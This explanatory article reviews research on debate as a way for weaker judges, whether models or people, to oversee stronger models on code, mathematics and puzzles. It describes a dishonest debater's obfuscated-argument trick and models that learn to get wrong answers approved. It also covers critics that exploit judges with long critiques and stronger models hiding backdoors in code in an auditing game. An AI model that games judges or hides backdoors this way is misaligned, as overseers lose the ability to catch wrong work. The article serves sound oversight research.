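Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses a huge number that is not prime but whose factors neither debater knows. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick, but they found similar arguments about physics questions that were much harder to tell from honest ones.

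Suppose a submitter gives a 1,000-step argument that a patch to an encryption library never leaks the key, and one step is false. The critic may strongly suspect a leak because similar code has leaked before, but be unable to find the false step. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The debate would look much the same to the judge if the patch were safe and all 1,000 steps were true.

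*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution, in which the critic can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Its example is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose the claim is false. If Alice, who defends it, cites 66 papers as support, at least 17 of them do not support it, so Bob, the critic, has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she cites only 50, a single paper that does not support the claim is enough to overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she relies on the second kind of argument.

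Arguments about code are often fragile in this way, because one wrong line can break a program. The new protocol therefore seems least helpful for claims that every part of a patch is correct. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats the judge's verdicts as a black box.

### Early experiments on code

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried debate with judges who could not program. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the real output after either a debate or a consultancy. The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then abandoned the project.

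The models defended wrong answers poorly. One consultant claimed that a sentence metaphorically met a condition in the code, and a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. On harder problems, the models defending the right answers made mistakes too. Judges recognized dishonest consultants so often that debate had little room to improve the judges' accuracy, so the pilots are not evidence against debate.

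In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment with nine tasks and model judges. Only one task involved code, and it was easy. The judge had to choose between two short Python solutions to a school arithmetic problem, both written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, only one of which gave the right answer. A judge could do this by working out the arithmetic, so the task provides little evidence about reviewing patches.

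Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge that answers alone is a harder baseline. On text tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, including the coding task, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate than it was alone and made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

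Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts of 12 logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater often pointed out the real flaw. A critic can therefore explain a flaw correctly without changing the judge's verdict.

### February 2026: worse than consultancy

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which models wrote their own solutions and chose their own positions. The weaker GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were Python problems from BigCodeBench+ and reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI. The judge saw either one solution or two competing ones, and the debaters either gave their first attempt at each speech or chose the best of four.

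These choices produced 16 conditions. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of them, no clear difference in four, and more accurate verdicts in one, which used puzzles. Showing the judge only the solutions, without any speeches, worked at least as well as either method in nearly every condition.

The most worrying result came from GPT-5-mini on the Python problems, when the judge saw two solutions. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right in 62% of consultancies but only 11% of debates. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

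### May 2026: better results with a critic

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results from proposer-critic debate, in which a model proposes one solution and the same model, acting as critic, decides whether it agrees. The proposer and critic then speak for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, only the proposer speaks. The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, whose tests determined which solutions were correct.

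Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which averages one score for correct solutions and one for wrong solutions:

F1 (correct) = 2 × correct accepted ÷ (2 × correct accepted + wrong accepted + correct rejected)

F1 (wrong) = 2 × wrong rejected ÷ (2 × wrong rejected + wrong accepted + correct rejected)

The hypothetical reviewer introduced at the start accepted 54 of 60 correct patches and rejected 30 of 40 wrong ones. Its F1 score is 87% for correct patches and 79% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 83%. A reviewer that accepted all 100 patches would be right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 38%, because its F1 for wrong patches would be zero.

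The table shows how much debate changed macro-F1 compared with consultancy. It also gives the share of problems that each model solved alone.

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
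| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, but in only one of the three that involved code. Chance could easily explain the changes in the other two code pairings. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its false rejection rate stayed about the same. This means the judges got better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, rather than just becoming stricter.

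The 14-point gain on code depended partly on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance after consultancy and left it about the same after debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate. The gain does not seem to come just from using more computation, because adding a second consultant did not eliminate it.

Too much had changed since February to tell why the results improved. The models were newer, the contest problems had better tests, and the main measure was different. The proposer-critic format cannot be the whole explanation, because eight of the 16 February conditions already used one solution and a critic. The published counts imply that debate did worse than consultancy in five of those eight. The February results may also have been weaker because GPT-5-mini solved most of the Python problems, which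 left the critic few mistakes to find.

### Mathematics, and a tougher baseline

In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added more than 700 mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 for the three pairings tested on both code and mathematics. In the first column of results, the judge saw the solution but no speeches.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
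|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 78.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

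Debate beat consultancy in two of the three mathematics pairings. But consultancy had made all three judges do worse than they did with the solution alone, apparently because the proposer persuaded them to accept wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate only reversed this decline. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with the solution alone. On code, debate improved that pairing's result by 17 points over the solution alone, so its improvement there does not depend on the comparison with consultancy.

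A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied that the larger Qwen judge's ordinary accuracy on code had also risen, by 7.6 points. They calculated that random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would produce only about one point of the difference in macro-F1.

### When a critic helps the judge

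Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help:

1. The critic must be better at classifying solutions as correct or wrong than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
2. The judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

To meet the first condition, the critic must be better than the judge it is paired with, as well as better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debating model was better at checking than at writing in all five of the May pairings, yet debate failed in two. In the gpt-oss pairing on code, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither critic had much to add.

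To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge would have to follow the code with an empty list rather than just summarise the critic's claim. The larger Qwen judge worked through the problem in 98% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

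These conditions rest on only five pairings. Both held in the three where debate helped and neither held in the other two, so it is unclear from these results whether both are necessary. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and two of the three were on puzzles. A random ranking of the five pairings would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues considered more than one possible explanation and call their account a hypothesis.

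The June results from Elasky and colleagues also raise doubts about how much the judges checked. The larger Qwen judge was right 88% of the time when the critic was right but 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, the figures were 90% and 56%. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Still, the judge that appeared to check almost every time was no less affected by the critic's mistakes. The researchers suspect that judges often just approve what the critic says.

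If so, the improvement comes mostly from the stronger model's assessment of its own solution, which the weaker judge repeats. That could be useful as long as the critic tries to be accurate. It would offer little protection against a capable model that tried to get its wrong code accepted, since the same model writes the code and critiques it.

### Whether the debaters need to answer each other

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the May experiments. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

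The original argument for debate depends on replies. If a critic makes a false objection, the submitter is supposed to expose it, and the critic can then attack any falsehood in the reply. A single opening statement is closer to CriticGPT's critiques, so the May results are better evidence for giving a judge one independent critique than for debate. Replies may matter more when the critic gains from making false objections, but the critic in these experiments was free to agree.

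*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested a critic that gained from objecting. Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%. With an even weaker judge, adding a rebuttal helped prevent the model from exploiting the judge.

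The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which they acknowledge can prevent a critic from explaining a real fault properly. Faults that involve several files might be especially hard to explain within that limit.

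### People and weaker models as judges

Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people without relevant expertise choose between a true and a false statement on a science or technology topic, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

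The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain. Accuracy after debate was still only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve than the human judges because they already answered most questions correctly. But when the researchers told half of the judges to hold false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%, only two of the five larger models improved significantly.

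These debates did not involve code. A person can often compare two accounts of aviation history using general knowledge, but may not know whether a particular line of code changes a variable. The closest evidence from people judging code is McAleese and colleagues' contest experiment, in which critiques did not significantly help contractors choose the correct program.

### A growing gap between judge and debaters

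Oversight would have to keep working as models move further ahead of their judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how this gap in ability affects several oversight games. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts how often one player beats another. It measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. A 400-point gap there means people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

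At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in code auditing. The debates were about general-knowledge questions. In code auditing, a stronger model hid a backdoor in a program and a weaker model tried to spot it. The altered program had to pass its original tests but produce a wrong result on an input the stronger model chose.

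A debate judge that guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no better than guessing. The two percentages therefore do not show that debate is five times as effective. In all the games, success generally fell as the gap grew.

The 10.0% estimate is uncertain because it comes from lines fitted to the results. In the games Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest models won little more than half the time against the weakest auditors. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they hid working backdoors no better than weaker models did.

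### Debate and executed tests

In a contest such as SwingArena, running the tests determines who scores. The judge has much less to do than in a debate, because nobody has to predict what the program will do by reading it. The judge still has to know whether the test expects the right result. The table shows how the work is divided between the tests and the judge for four possible objections to a patch.

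| Objection | What running the code can settle | What the judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "It crashes on an empty file" | Whether it crashes | Usually nothing |
| "It rejects the username joe+news" | Whether it rejects the name | Whether usernames may contain a plus sign |
| "Some input makes it reveal the key" | Only whether the inputs tried reveal the key | Whether an argument about all other inputs is sound |
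| "It copies code that already exists elsewhere" | Nothing important | Whether the project should accept the duplication |

Tests of a program's behaviour cannot show that a requirement is wrong or missing, or that working code is needlessly hard to maintain. Li and colleagues describe a similar limit in training, where automatic checks capture less of what matters as tasks become broader. Debate can at least raise questions about requirements and maintainability. Disagreements between Elasky and Nakasako's debaters often exposed problems in the benchmark itself. The researchers found that 171 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 original tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous descriptions.

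Other faults would show up in a test only if someone knew what to try. Almost any set of tests would miss a backdoor that opens for one secret 20-character password. A critic that reads the code could point out the password, and a single run with that password would then confirm the backdoor.

In a sensible combination, the critic would therefore supply an input wherever possible, the computer would run the program on it, and the judge would consider only what remained in dispute. The experiments on code described here did not test this, since the judges worked from the problem, the program and the models' arguments. How much the combination would help depends on the kind of question left for the judge. A website's owner can decide whether usernames may contain plus signs without reading any code, but cannot use the same knowledge to check a 1,000-step argument that an encryption library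 is safe.
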